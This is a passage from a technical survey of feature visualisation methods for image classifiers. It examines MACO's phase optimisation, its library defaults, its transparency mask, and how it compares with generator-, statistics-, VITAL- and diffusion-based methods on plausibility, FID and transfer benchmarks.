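Placing crops at random may also be part of the reason MACO images tend to repeat their motifs, a fault that Görgün and colleagues found on several networks. Every crop has to excite the unit by itself, which favours putting the same motif everywhere, and a 512-pixel image has room for sixteen average crops side by side.

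### From the formula to the software

The published formula describes only a grey image, with one number per pixel, and doesn't limit the range of those numbers, so a pixel can become very bright where many crests coincide. Serre Lab's *Horama*, a library by Thomas Serre's group at Brown University, contains the official PyTorch reproduction of MACO. Its range of pixel values is −2.5 to 2.5 by default and should be set to match the range the network expects. DEEL-AI's *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)* documents the TensorFlow version in Xplique, a toolbox from DEEL, the research project in which Fel and colleagues developed MACO. The default range there is −1 to 1. Both libraries must therefore bring the pixels into range after the inverse transform, but their documentation doesn't specify how.

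If the software only rescales the whole image, every magnitude changes by the same factor and the proportions stay the same. Passing the image through a sigmoid, as Lucent does, would change the proportions, and the effect can be estimated from a single wave. A sigmoid flattens the crests of a wave of magnitude 2, which adds a wave with three times the frequency and about 7 per cent of the original magnitude. Under an inverse-frequency rule, the image should already contain a wave at that frequency with 33 per cent of the original magnitude, so the sigmoid would change that wave's magnitude by up to a fifth, or more if the contrast is higher.

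Mixing the colours after the inverse transform, as the Fourier method does, would loosen the constraint further. Suppose the software fixes the magnitudes of three uncorrelated values $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ at the same $r$, then mixes them to give each pair of colours a correlation of 0.9. The green value is then $0.9u_1 + 0.44u_2$. At a given frequency, green has a magnitude of $1.34r$ if $u_1$ and $u_2$ are in step, and $0.46r$ if they are half a turn apart. The optimiser could therefore make green nearly three times as strong by changing only a phase. Squashing and colour mixing would both make the exact constraint approximate, although neither would allow unlimited growth.

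The libraries also differ from the published experiments in their default settings:

| Setting | Paper | Xplique | Horama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image width | 512 pixels | 512 pixels | 1,000 pixels |
| Steps | 256 | 256 | 1,000 |
| Noise | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Crop size | 25% on average | falls from 50% to 5% | 20 to 25% |
| Crops per step | not given | 32 | 6 |
| Finest wave in a crop (cycles) | 64 | 128, falling to 13 | 100 to 125 |

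The last row uses the same calculation as before, and waves above 112 cycles are too fine for a 224-pixel input. It shows that the crop plays a different role in each version. Horama's crops are about as wide as the network's input, so hardly any fine detail is missing. Xplique's last crops are only about 26 pixels wide, and the software enlarges them almost ninefold. The network then receives soft, magnified patches, and the optimiser can only add detail that is visible at that scale.

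MACO therefore has fewer settings than the 2017 recipe. A user no longer chooses the scales $w$ or the weight of a penalty, but still chooses the image size, the learning rate, the number of steps, the noise, the size and number of the crops, and the pixel range. According to the Horama documentation, "it's crucial to fine-tune the hyperparameters", which brings back the problem of choosing settings by eye. Version 0.3.0 of *Horama* also gives MACO a setting called "penalty", with a default of 1.0, that doesn't appear in an earlier description of the library. The documentation doesn't explain what it penalises. If it penalises some property of the image, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that MACO was the first method to do without explicit regularisation.

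### Natural magnitudes don't make a natural image

Before the first optimisation step, the MACO image already has exactly the magnitudes the constraint requires, but it looks like soft clouds because its phases are random. The constraint therefore can't ensure that the results "lie in the space of natural images", although Fel and colleagues claim in their abstract that it does. DEEL-AI's narrower claim, that the images lie in that space "in the Fourier domain", is more accurate.

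The magnitudes determine how similar pixels a given distance and direction apart are, on average, across the whole image. They don't determine whether the image contains an edge, an eye or a wheel. Almost any set of phases produces a cloud-like texture, and only a tiny fraction of the images the constraint allows show recognisable things.

Most photographs don't satisfy the constraint either. A photograph of a brick wall has strong waves at the spacing of the bricks, but few other photographs share that spacing, so averaging over a large collection smooths out such peaks. An image with the averaged magnitudes also has somewhat less energy than a typical photograph, because the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares.

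MACO has an advantage over methods that use a learned prior because nothing in $r$ describes a particular object, such as a dog or a bell pepper. If a dog's face appears, it came from the phases, which started at random and changed only in response to the network's gradient. With a generator trained on photographs, the face could have come from the generator. The drawback is that MACO gives the optimiser little help in arranging the parts of an object, so a picture may contain a plausible dog's snout in five places without containing a whole dog.

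### Do people recognise objects by phase?

MACO relies on the claim that people recognise objects by phase, not magnitude. If that is true, a method can fix the magnitudes and still produce recognisable pictures. The oldest work Fel and colleagues cite for this claim is *The importance of phase in signals* (Oppenheim and Lim, 1981).

A row of eight pixels shows why phase matters. A single bright pixel is a sum of waves of equal magnitude that all have a crest at that pixel. If the magnitudes instead fall in inverse proportion to frequency but the phases stay the same, the crests still coincide and the pixel is still much brighter than the others, with a value of 2.08 compared with 0.22 for each of its two neighbours. If the magnitudes stay equal but the phases are random, the crests no longer coincide and the bright pixel generally disappears.

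The evidence is mixed, however. *Image phase or amplitude? Rapid scene categorization is an amplitude-based process* (Guyader, Chauvin and colleagues, 2004) is also cited for the general statement, but its title contradicts that statement, because amplitude is another word for magnitude.

The two claims may still be compatible, since recognising an object is a different task from sorting scenes at a glance. A city street contains many vertical and horizontal edges, while a beach has mainly a long horizon. The magnitudes of waves in different orientations reflect such differences without recording where things are. Telling a dog from a cat requires knowing how the parts fit together, which depends on phase. If so, the argument for MACO is good for objects and weaker for scenes. ImageNet contains both objects and scenes, including the grocery store mentioned earlier. One could test this by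 computing $r$ from photographs of a single scene class and checking whether people find the resulting pictures easier to name. Using class-specific magnitudes throughout would require photographs of every class, which MACO was designed to avoid.

A larger gap in the argument is that it concerns the person looking at the picture rather than the network. If people mainly use phase, fixing the magnitudes makes the picture no harder for them to read, but the unit may still respond to magnitude. A unit that detects fine stripes, for example, responds more when the fine waves are stronger, and experiments on human vision can't show how common such units are.

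### The transparency mask

MACO pictures often contain repeated or unimportant patches, which may lead viewers to see meaning in parts of the picture that hardly affect the unit. Fel and colleagues therefore compute a mask that makes such parts transparent. Earlier work had already used transparency, but that approach takes extra programming and computing time. The MACO mask uses numbers that the optimisation produces anyway. To find the gradient for the phases, backpropagation first has to find the gradient for the pixels:

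$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\varphi} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial\varphi}$$

The program stores $\partial L/\partial x$ at every step and averages the results at the end. Pixels with large gradients stay visible, and the rest fade out. This resembles SmoothGrad, a 2017 method that cleans up a saliency map by averaging it over many noisy copies of a photograph, but MACO averages over the successive states of the image.

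The paper describes an average of the gradients, while DEEL-AI describes a sum of their absolute values. Dividing by the number of steps doesn't affect a mask, but taking absolute values does. If the gradient at a pixel is 0.3 in one step and −0.3 in the next, the average is zero and the pixel disappears, even though the unit was sensitive to it both times. The sum of absolute values is 0.6, so the pixel stays.

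The mask depends partly on where the crops fell. If crops a quarter as wide as the image are placed uniformly at random, a pixel in the centre lies inside 11 per cent of them. A pixel near a corner, 5 per cent of the width away from both edges, lies inside only 0.4 per cent, so it collects gradient about 25 times less often. The mask would therefore favour the centre even if the unit responded equally to every part of the picture. Fading the corners is partly justified, since few crops included them during optimisation, but a faded corner doesn't mean that the unit doesn't respond to what is there. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of crops that included it would remove the bias.

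The mask also sums gradients from the whole run, including the early steps when the picture still looked like a cloud. It therefore shows where changes would have raised the response during the run, and these areas may not be the ones that matter most in the finished picture. One could test this by covering the visible and faded parts in turn and measuring how far the response drops.

### Logits and inner channels

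MACO constrains the image, not the target, so it works with any $L$ that has a gradient. Fel and colleagues used it on the logits of FlexiViT, ViT and a 50-layer ResNet, and on single channels at several depths of the two transformers. For FlexiViT, they show channels from blocks 1, 2, 6 and 10. They remark that the class images become more abstract as the networks get more complex, so the constraint doesn't remove all the differences between old and new networks.

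The ViT pictures in the MACO paper also contain what it calls phantom objects, which it takes as a sign that the network isn't very sensitive to hue. The paper attributes this to training, which commonly includes random changes of colour. That is plausible, because a network that has learned to ignore hue wouldn't steer the optimiser towards any particular one. But the odd colours could also come from how MACO handles colour. Recolouring ordinary photographs and comparing the logits would distinguish the two explanations.

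The Xplique version of MACO accepts only one objective at a time, unlike the library's Fourier method. This rules out the diversity term from *Feature Visualization*, which works on several images at once. To look for several facets of a unit, a user has to run MACO repeatedly from different random phases, and the results may not differ.

### Feature inversion

Feature inversion optimises an image to produce activations in a chosen layer similar to those produced by a particular photograph. The image should reproduce what the layer has retained from the photograph, while anything the network has discarded by that point can change. Fel and colleagues applied this to the penultimate layer of a ViT and used the transparency mask to clean up the results.

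The magnitude constraint has a drawback specific to inversion. The reconstruction must have the average magnitudes rather than the photograph's own, so MACO couldn't reproduce the photograph exactly even if a layer kept every detail. When fine brickwork is missing from the reconstruction, the network may have discarded it, or the average spectrum may have too little energy at that frequency. Using the photograph's own magnitudes for $r$ would remove this ambiguity. It would also reveal part of the answer, though an image of a row of clouds could have the same magnitudes.

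### Pictures of concepts

Fel and colleagues also used MACO to draw concepts found by CRAFT, a method that several of them had published earlier. CRAFT collects a layer's activations for many pieces of images in a table $A$, with one row per piece and one column per channel. It then looks for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product is close to the first:

$$A \approx UV$$

Each row of $V$ is a direction in activation space, which CRAFT calls a concept, and $U$ gives the strength of each concept in each piece. Since no entries are negative, concepts cannot cancel each other out. In the last pooled layer of ResNet50, each direction consists of 2,048 numbers.

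To visualise a concept, MACO adjusts the phases to align the image's activations as closely as possible with the concept's direction. This is stricter than requiring a large activation along that direction, because an image that also strongly activates several other concepts would meet that requirement but be poorly aligned.

Serre Lab's *LENS Project* website lists the ten most important concepts for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a ResNet50. Each concept has a MACO picture, crops of photographs that activate it, and an importance score. A score of 30 per cent means the concept supplies 30 per cent of the summed logits over the images that the network assigns to the class. For "espresso", the concepts include black coffee, foam, latte art and the handle of the cup. The site marks the handle as a bias, because a cup can have a handle whatever it contains. The site also lists similar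 concepts from other classes, which can help explain a wrong classification.

The crops are meant to guard against confirmation bias by letting viewers check a guess based on the picture against real examples. They make the site more useful but weaker as evidence for MACO, because someone who sees a curved shape next to a dozen photographs of cup handles will see a handle in it, and might not have done so from the picture alone. The labels also depend on human judgement, since CRAFT supplies directions and photographs and a person has to decide that these represent foam.

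In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) explains why he wanted such pictures. User tests had shown that saliency maps helped people find biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. One of his two hypotheses was that the maps show where a network's evidence lies but not what it is. He used CRAFT to find what the evidence is and MACO to visualise the resulting directions. Here the MACO picture is one of several aids, and a bad one does less harm because image crops appear next to it.

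Görgün and colleagues later compared MACO with their own method, VITAL, which starts from a random image and matches its features in several layers to those of photographs from ImageNet's training set.

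## Methods that take more from real images: generators, matched statistics and diffusion

MACO takes only an average spectrum from real photographs, which reduces noise but does little to arrange the parts of an object. Other methods produce more coherent images by using a generator trained on photographs, the activations that photographs typically cause inside the network, or a full model of which images are likely. The more a method takes from photographs, the harder it is to tell whether something in the image came from them or from the unit.

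### Optimising the input of a generator

A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, optimised the code instead of the pixels. Their generator had learned to reconstruct a photograph from the 4,096 numbers that one of CaffeNet's later layers computes from it. Training rewarded the generator for producing images that were close to the original in both pixels and features, and that a second network, the discriminator, could not tell from real ones.

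To visualise a unit, the program repeats these steps, leaving the weights of both networks alone:

1. Generate an image $G(y)$ from the current code $y$.
2. Run the image through the network under study and read off the unit's response.
3. Backpropagate through that network, and then through the generator, to find the gradient for the code.
4. Update the code, and clip each of its numbers to a range measured on real photographs.

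The objective is $L(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\|$, with a small $\lambda$ of 0.005. If $g$ is the gradient for the pixels and $J$ is the matrix that describes how the image changes with the code, then one step (ignoring the penalty and the clipping) changes the image by about

$$\eta\,JJ^{\mathsf T}g$$

This has the same form as the colour step in the Fourier method, but the Fourier method never sets a scale to zero, so it can still reach every image. The generator's code has only 4,096 numbers, while an image has about 150,000 values, so the generator can produce only a small subset of the possible images. Any part of the gradient that points out of this subset is lost, so noise like the bell pepper pattern disappears if the generator can't produce it.

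The pictures also depend on which layer's code the generator uses. Generators that invert CaffeNet's convolutional layers produced pictures with many repeated fragments. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because each number in a convolutional layer's code controls only a small area, so the optimiser has to adjust each area without information about whether the image should show one robin or four. Each number in the later layer's code affects the whole image.

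The method still worked less well on newer networks. Its pictures for GoogLeNet were worse than those for CaffeNet, and those for a 50-layer ResNet were worse again. This is probably because the generator had learned to invert CaffeNet and suited other designs less well, though greater depth might also have weakened the gradient. Training a new generator for each network would help separate these explanations, but it takes a lot of computation.

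Nguyen and colleagues also tested how much of the picture came from the generator. They trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. They shuffled the quarters of each altered photograph for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the images for the third. The same generator then produced mostly coherent objects for the ordinary classes, and cut-up, miscoloured or blurred ones for the altered classes.

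In another experiment, the researchers took the few photographs that showed a whole school bus in a standard view, about 2 per cent of the class, and made them a separate class. The original "school bus" unit had produced images with the bus off to one side, while the new unit produced a whole bus with wheels and windows.

These are good experiments because the generator stays fixed and only the network changes, so any difference in the pictures must come from the network. However, a shuffled photograph still consists of pieces of photographs, which the generator can draw. The generator did poorly on some of CaffeNet's hidden units that an older method with hand-made penalties had shown to respond to human and animal faces. Someone who saw only the generator's pictures could easily have missed what these units detect.

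### Matching stored statistics

DeepInversion gets information about real images from the network itself. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Dreaming to Distill* to create training images for a second network when the original data are unavailable. Many convolutional networks have batch-normalisation layers, which keep a running mean and variance for each channel during training. These statistics stay in the finished network.

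DeepInversion starts from noise and lowers the classification loss for a chosen class, with the usual penalties on total variation and the norm. It adds a further penalty:

$$\sum_l \|\mu_l(x) - m_l\| + \sum_l \|\sigma^2_l(x) - v_l\|$$

Here $\mu_l(x)$ and $\sigma^2_l(x)$ are the channel means and variances in layer $l$ for the images being optimised, and $m_l$ and $v_l$ are the stored values.

This penalty discourages repetition. Suppose a channel has 49 positions and, in photographs, typically has an activation of 5 at two of them and 0 elsewhere. Its mean is then 0.2 and its variance about 1. If the optimiser copies the motif to 24 positions, the mean rises to 2.4 and the variance to 6.2, far from the stored values.

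A ResNet-50 stores about 53,000 of these means and variances, fewer than the 393,000 magnitudes in the spectrum of a 512-pixel colour image. They still hold more of the information that matters for a picture, because they describe features the network has learned, such as fur or wheels, rather than the strengths of waves.

The stored values are averages over every class, so a picture of a single class should not match them. A picture of a goldfish, for example, should not contain wheel features at their average level. DeepInversion therefore optimises a batch of images together and applies the penalty to the whole batch. Görgün and colleagues found that DeepInversion's results depend heavily on the batch size.

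DeepInversion is also limited as a method of feature visualisation because it produces pictures of classes, not of units inside the network. It also needs batch normalisation, which vision transformers lack, so it doesn't work on the networks for which readable pictures are hardest to get.

### VITAL: matching sorted activations

VITAL (Görgün and colleagues, 2025) replaces the stored averages with activations from a few photographs chosen for the unit. For a class, it uses 50 random training photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, it cuts the training photographs into patches, ranks the patches by the unit's average activation, and keeps the top ones, at most one per photograph.

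The program then adjusts the image until each channel has about the same spread of activations as it has for these references. Suppose a channel has four positions and there are two reference photographs, with activations of (0, 0.2, 3.0, 0.4) and (2.0, 0, 0.6, 0.2). The current image has a repeated motif and activations of (1.8, 2.0, 1.9, 2.1). The loss for this channel comes from three steps:

1. Sort each reference, which gives (0, 0.2, 0.4, 3.0) and (0, 0.2, 0.6, 2.0), and average them rank by rank to get (0, 0.2, 0.5, 2.5).
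2. Give each position in the current image the averaged value of the same rank. The lowest activation, 1.8, gets a target of 0, and the highest, 2.1, gets 2.5. The full target is (0, 0.5, 0.2, 2.5).
3. Compute the mean squared difference between the activations and the target, which is 2.1 here.

The gradient of this loss lowers the first three activations and raises the fourth, so one strong motif replaces four moderate ones. VITAL sums the loss over all channels in several layers and backpropagates the gradient to the pixels. Matching early layers adds colour and texture, and matching later layers adds shape.

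Matching only means and variances would miss part of this. The averaged profile (0, 0.2, 0.5, 2.5) has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of almost exactly 1, and so does (−0.2, −0.2, 1.8, 1.8). DeepInversion's penalty would therefore be nearly the same for one strong motif as for two weaker ones. Görgün and colleagues match the whole distribution because activations often don't follow the bell curve that a mean and a variance describe.

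However, sorting discards the positions of the activations. The references determine how many strong activations a channel should have, but not where they should be or how they should line up with those of other channels. This fits what Görgün and colleagues report, which is that VITAL has trouble with complex arrangements such as an ambulance or a vacuum cleaner, and that its Persian cat has an unrealistic structure.

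Matching also copies irrelevant content from the references. The patches that most strongly activate an ear detector may also contain grass, which activates other channels. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit before matching. It computes relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the unit's response and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer according to their contributions. If a grass channel has an activation of 3 and a relevance of 0, the product is 0, so the loss does not favour drawing grass.

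VITAL can also sort its reference patches into groups before generating pictures. One channel of ResNet-50 responds to both burritos and the bodies of dogs. MACO merges the two into a single picture, but VITAL produced a separate picture for each. This grouping works much like the use of averaged photographs in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*.

For classes, VITAL normally leaves out the relevance weights, so its loss doesn't contain the class's logit, and the label only selects the photographs. Swapping the final-layer weights for "tiger" and "tabby cat" would make the network confuse the two classes but wouldn't change VITAL's tiger picture. The picture shows how photographs of tigers activate the network, and part of that activation may have no effect on the tiger score.

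Görgün and colleagues tried adding the weights for classes too. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the stem disappeared and mainly the cap remained. They describe this as a trade-off between a picture that people can easily understand and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning.

### Steering a diffusion model with text

A text-to-image diffusion model can draw almost anything a person can describe, so some methods search for a prompt whose image excites the unit. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) optimises the prompt by gradient ascent. In its simplest form, the prompt has one adjustable token, a list of numbers in the space where the model represents words, which need not match any actual word. The diffusion model turns the prompt and random noise into an image, the classifier responds to the image, and the gradient passes back through both models to the token.

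The noise changes at every step. With fixed noise, the prompt would be optimised to produce one particular image, whereas a prompt that works with any noise produces a set of images. Part of the prompt can also stay fixed, for example by starting it with "the shape of" to direct the search towards shapes. To keep the computation manageable, Pennisi and colleagues used a fast diffusion model that needs fewer than ten denoising steps.

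The resulting pictures can reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong features. For the "padlock" output of a robust ResNet-50, DiffExplainer produced a pattern of wood with no padlock. Prompting the diffusion model with "padlock" would not produce this image, so the classifier must have influenced the result.

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, restricted the prompt to real words. BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words, fills the blanks in a sentence, and the diffusion model generates an image from the result. The optimiser changes BERT's choice of words by adjusting only a list of numbers placed in front of the sentence. Because the gradient was too weak after passing through so many networks, Carnemolla and colleagues added a second objective that pushes BERT's output towards words that have worked well so far.

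They call the method "data-free" because it doesn't need the classifier's training images or their labels. It still depends on what BERT and the diffusion model learned from very large collections of text and images. To check whether this biased the results, they started some searches with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and found that the search still recovered features of the right class. This shows that a misleading starting word does little harm, but it doesn't test for gaps in the models' knowledge, since both models had already learned about lions and tigers.

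Prompts are better suited to classes than to units inside a network, because class names are already words. A unit in a middle layer may detect a particular curve or texture for which no prompt exists. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) call this limitation an information bottleneck in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*.

### Sampling instead of maximising

Zhou and colleagues also object to looking for a single best image. Let $p$ be the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ the unit's response. They look for a distribution $q$ whose images excite the unit to some chosen level on average, but which otherwise stays as close as possible to $p$:

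$$\min_q\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[s(x)]\ge m$$

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and grows when $q$ favours images that are rare under $p$. To solve the problem, one adds a multiplier $\beta$ for the condition on the response and another, $\mu$, to make the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $q(x)$ to zero gives

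$$\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + 1 - \beta s(x) + \mu = 0$$

and therefore

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

So each image keeps its natural probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with the response. Take four kinds of image, with made-up probabilities and responses:

| Kind of image | Share under $p$ | Response | Share under $q$, $\beta=2$ | Share under $q$, $\beta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
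| Unrelated photograph | 90% | 0 | 43% | 5% |
| Weak example | 9% | 1 | 31% | 10% |
| Strong example | 1% | 2 | 26% | 23% |
| Fine noise | one in a trillion | 10 | 0.02% | 61% |

Unconstrained maximisation would always produce the noise. With $\beta=2$, noise almost never appears in the samples because it is too rare to begin with, but with $\beta=3$ it makes up most of them. The protection therefore depends on keeping $\beta$ moderate.

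Zhou and colleagues argue that even a good penalty can't fully fix maximisation. Maximising $s(x)-\lambda R(x)$, where $R$ is a penalty, is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $e^{s(x)-\lambda R(x)}$. But the most probable single outcome can be very untypical. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. That sequence will practically never occur, because nearly all the probability belongs to the many sequences with about 600 heads. An image has far more than 1,000 values, so the most probable image may likewise lack the variation found in every real one. On this view, maximisation gives an exaggerated picture even with a perfect prior.

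They apply this criticism to the Fourier method, MACO and VITAL, but it fits the last two less well. MACO holds every frequency at its average strength, so the optimiser can't remove ordinary variation from the spectrum, though it can still produce untypical phases. VITAL optimises for typical activations rather than the highest possible ones.

Their own method, EnergyDPS, draws samples from an approximation of $q$. The gradient of $\log q$ is $\nabla\log p + \beta\nabla s$, and a diffusion model already supplies an estimate of the first term, since that is what it uses to remove noise. The procedure is:

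1. Start from random noise.
2. Let the diffusion model predict the clean image hidden in the current noisy one.
3. Compute the unit's response to this prediction, and the gradient of the response with respect to the noisy image.
4. Take an ordinary denoising step, then move the image a little along that gradient, in proportion to $\beta$.
5. Repeat until no noise is left.

EnergyDPS needs no prompt and no extra training. Running it several times produces a set of images that shows some of the variety the unit responds to. Zhou and colleagues applied it to sparse-autoencoder-type features of DINOv3, a recent vision network. It produced images of heart-shaped objects for one feature and wing-like patterns for another. The method is slower and needs more memory than optimising a single image, because it backpropagates through many denoising steps.

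### Whose content does the image show?

*Feature Visualization* places all such methods on a scale from unconstrained optimisation to a search through photographs. As the prior gets stronger, the pictures become more realistic and the method behaves more like a search. The problem with the bird and the branch then returns, because a model of natural images tends to add the branch whether or not the unit responds to it.

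The main argument for weak priors such as MACO's is that with a stronger prior, one can't tell which parts of the picture come from the network being visualised. Görgün and colleagues make this argument against generative models, but their own method copies activations from photographs. Pennisi and colleagues object that a GAN, a generator trained against a discriminator, confines the search to its own training data, but they use a diffusion model, which has training data too.

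The argument for strong priors is that an unnatural image may excite a unit for reasons that never apply to photographs. Yin and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They used images made from a ResNet-34 to train a smaller network to imitate it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The smaller network reached 30 per cent accuracy on real photographs when the training images were made with only total variation and norm penalties, and 91 per cent when they also matched the stored statistics. The ResNet-34 had recognised the intended classes in both sets of training images, but its responses to the less natural set evidently revealed little about how it handles photographs. This result is about a whole network and doesn't show that any single image explains a unit correctly.

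Experiments can determine whether a picture's content comes from the network or the prior, but looking at the finished picture can't. Nguyen and colleagues changed the network while keeping the same prior. Görgün and colleagues instead changed the prior, by adding photographs of other classes to VITAL's references. The pictures got steadily worse as they added more photographs, so the references supply part of the content.

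Omissions are probably a more serious problem than additions. A researcher who suspects that the prior added a branch can remove the branch and measure the response again. But if the prior left something out, as the generator did with faces, a researcher looking at the picture has no reason to check.

### When the photographs lack what the unit detects

Suppose a unit responds most strongly to a pattern of coloured dots that has no name and appears in none of the real images a method uses. The steps of each method suggest what it would draw:

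| Method | What it takes from real images | Likely picture |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | Average strength of each wave | The dots, but faint if they need unusually strong waves |
| Generator (2016) | A generator trained on ImageNet | The most similar texture the generator can draw |
| DeepInversion (classes only) | Mean and variance of each channel | The dots, weakened where they disturb the stored statistics |
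| VITAL | Activations from about 50 photographs or patches | Whatever the chosen photographs have in common, without the dots |
| DiffExplainer | A text-to-image model | The most similar thing a prompt can produce |
| DEXTER | A text-to-image model and a language model | The most similar thing that words can describe |
| EnergyDPS | A diffusion model of natural images | Natural images that excite the unit moderately, with dots only if $\beta$ is large |

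In EnergyDPS, $q(x)$ is zero wherever $p(x)$ is zero, however strong the response. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images can miss evidence that matters to the network but doesn't look natural.

Whether such a miss matters depends on where the network is used. If the dots never appear in the images it receives, they explain none of the unit's responses in use, and a faithful picture can leave them out. But those images may differ from the ones used to build the prior. A generator trained on ImageNet could give a misleading picture of a network used on medical scans, because a pattern can be common in scans and absent from ImageNet. DeepInversion avoids this particular mismatch because its statistics come from the network's own training data.

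## How the images score on computed measures

Most comparisons of feature visualisations have relied on people looking at the images. To compare MACO with earlier methods more systematically, Fel and colleagues proposed three measures that a program can compute, and MACO scored best on all three. MACO also beat the Fourier method in most later comparisons by researchers with competing methods, but both scored poorly.

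### Plausibility, FID and transfer

The plausibility score measures how close a picture is to photographs of its class. A program runs the picture $x$ and the photographs $x_i$ through a network, takes a list of features $z$ for each, and finds the distance to the nearest photograph:

$$d(x) = \min_i \|z(x) - z(x_i)\|$$

Lower is better. The idea comes from Deep-KNN, a technique for detecting inputs that are unlike a network's training data.

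FID compares two whole sets of images, here the pictures and ImageNet's validation photographs. It uses features from the last layer of Inception v3, a successor of GoogLeNet. If the features have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ in the two sets, then

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature averages 1 in photographs and 4 in pictures, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, the FID is $9 + 0.25 = 9.25$. Doubling every feature value would raise it to 37 even though the images are the same, so an FID is meaningful only in comparison with other FIDs from the same network and layer.

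Fel and colleagues computed the score on only the central 299 by 299 pixels of each 512 by 512 image, about a third of its area.

The transferability score is the share of pictures that other classifiers assign to the intended class. Fel and colleagues used six classifiers: MobileNet, VGG16, Xception, EfficientNet, a small ConvNeXt and DenseNet. If a picture works only because of a quirk of the network that produced it, the others should misclassify it.

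All three scores apply only to pictures of logits, so they say nothing about channels or directions inside a network.

### Results on three networks

The benchmark used 500 images, each maximising one ImageNet logit, for FlexiViT, ViT and ResNetV2. It compared MACO with the Fourier method and with CBR, which optimises pixels directly under the same transformations as the Fourier method.

| Measure (lower is better) | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
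|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| | Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| | CBR | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| FID | MACO | 230.68 | 241.68 | 312.66 |
| | Fourier | 250.25 | 257.81 | 318.15 |
| | CBR | 247.12 | 268.59 | 346.41 |

MACO has the best value in every column, but the FID differences are modest. Its FID is lower than the Fourier method's by 8 per cent on FlexiViT, 6 per cent on ViT and less than 2 per cent on ResNetV2. The ResNetV2 difference may not be reliable. FID usually relies on the covariance matrix of 2,048 features, and 500 pictures give only a rough estimate of it because they can vary in at most 499 directions. On FlexiViT, plain pixel optimisation has a slightly better FID than the Fourier method, which is odd if FID tracks the quality that people see.

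The transfer results are much more clear-cut. Each cell gives the accuracy on MACO's pictures and then on the Fourier method's, in per cent:

| Classifier | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68 / 38 | 48 / 37 | 93 / 36 |
| VGG16 | 64 / 30 | 50 / 30 | 90 / 20 |
| Xception | 85 / 61 | 73 / 62 | 97 / 64 |
| EfficientNet | 88 / 25 | 63 / 25 | 82 / 21 |
| ConvNeXt | 96 / 52 | 84 / 55 | 93 / 60 |
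| DenseNet | 84 / 32 | 66 / 31 | 93 / 25 |

With 500 pictures, each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, so even the smallest gap, 48 per cent against 37, is unlikely to be due to chance. Averaged over the six classifiers, MACO scores 81 per cent on FlexiViT, 64 on ViT and 91 on ResNetV2, while the Fourier method scores between 38 and 40 on all three.

MACO's images for ResNetV2 have its best transfer score and its worst FID. Other networks classify them correctly nine times out of ten, yet in Inception's feature space they are further from photographs than the images for either transformer. An image can therefore contain enough evidence for its class and still look very unlike a photograph. All six test classifiers are convolutional, which may favour images from another convolutional network, though the Fourier method gains no such advantage on ResNetV2.

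### Taking MACO apart

The benchmark compares complete recipes, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from fixing the magnitudes. Fel and colleagues also ran an ablation on FlexiViT, in which they removed the transparency mask, then the crop as well, then the noise as well, and measured the result after each removal. The final version only optimises the phases under the magnitude constraint.

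This bare version has an FID of 324.5, compared with 312.5 for the Fourier method without its transformations. In this comparison, the images with natural magnitudes are slightly further from photographs, at least as measured with Inception v3, so the magnitude constraint alone does not account for MACO's better FID.

Most of the improvement appears when the other parts are added back. MACO gains about 94 points between its bare version and the benchmark, and the Fourier method gains about 62. The comparison is loose because it draws on two tables, but both gains are much larger than the 20-point gap between the complete methods.

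MACO may gain more because it can't leave any part of the spectrum empty. Every wave has its full natural strength from the start, including waves that the logit hardly depends on. If the gradient never arranges their phases usefully, they stay in the picture as cloudy clutter. The Fourier method can leave such waves weak. A random crop would help MACO because each small region has to raise the logit by itself, so less of the picture can remain clutter.

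The crop probably also encourages the repeated motifs discussed earlier. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024), which applied MACO to a large ViT, likewise attributes the tiled look of its pictures to the crop. If so, the crop brings the pictures closer to photographs on average but also produces one of their least photographic traits.

The mask also complicates the comparison. It only fades parts of the finished picture, so if it improves a score, it does so without changing what the optimiser found.

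The ablation does not include the Fourier method with MACO's own crop and noise, so it does not separate the effect of fixed magnitudes from the effect of better transformations. Görgün and colleagues later tested this combination on other networks, as described below.

### Higher logits, less natural pictures

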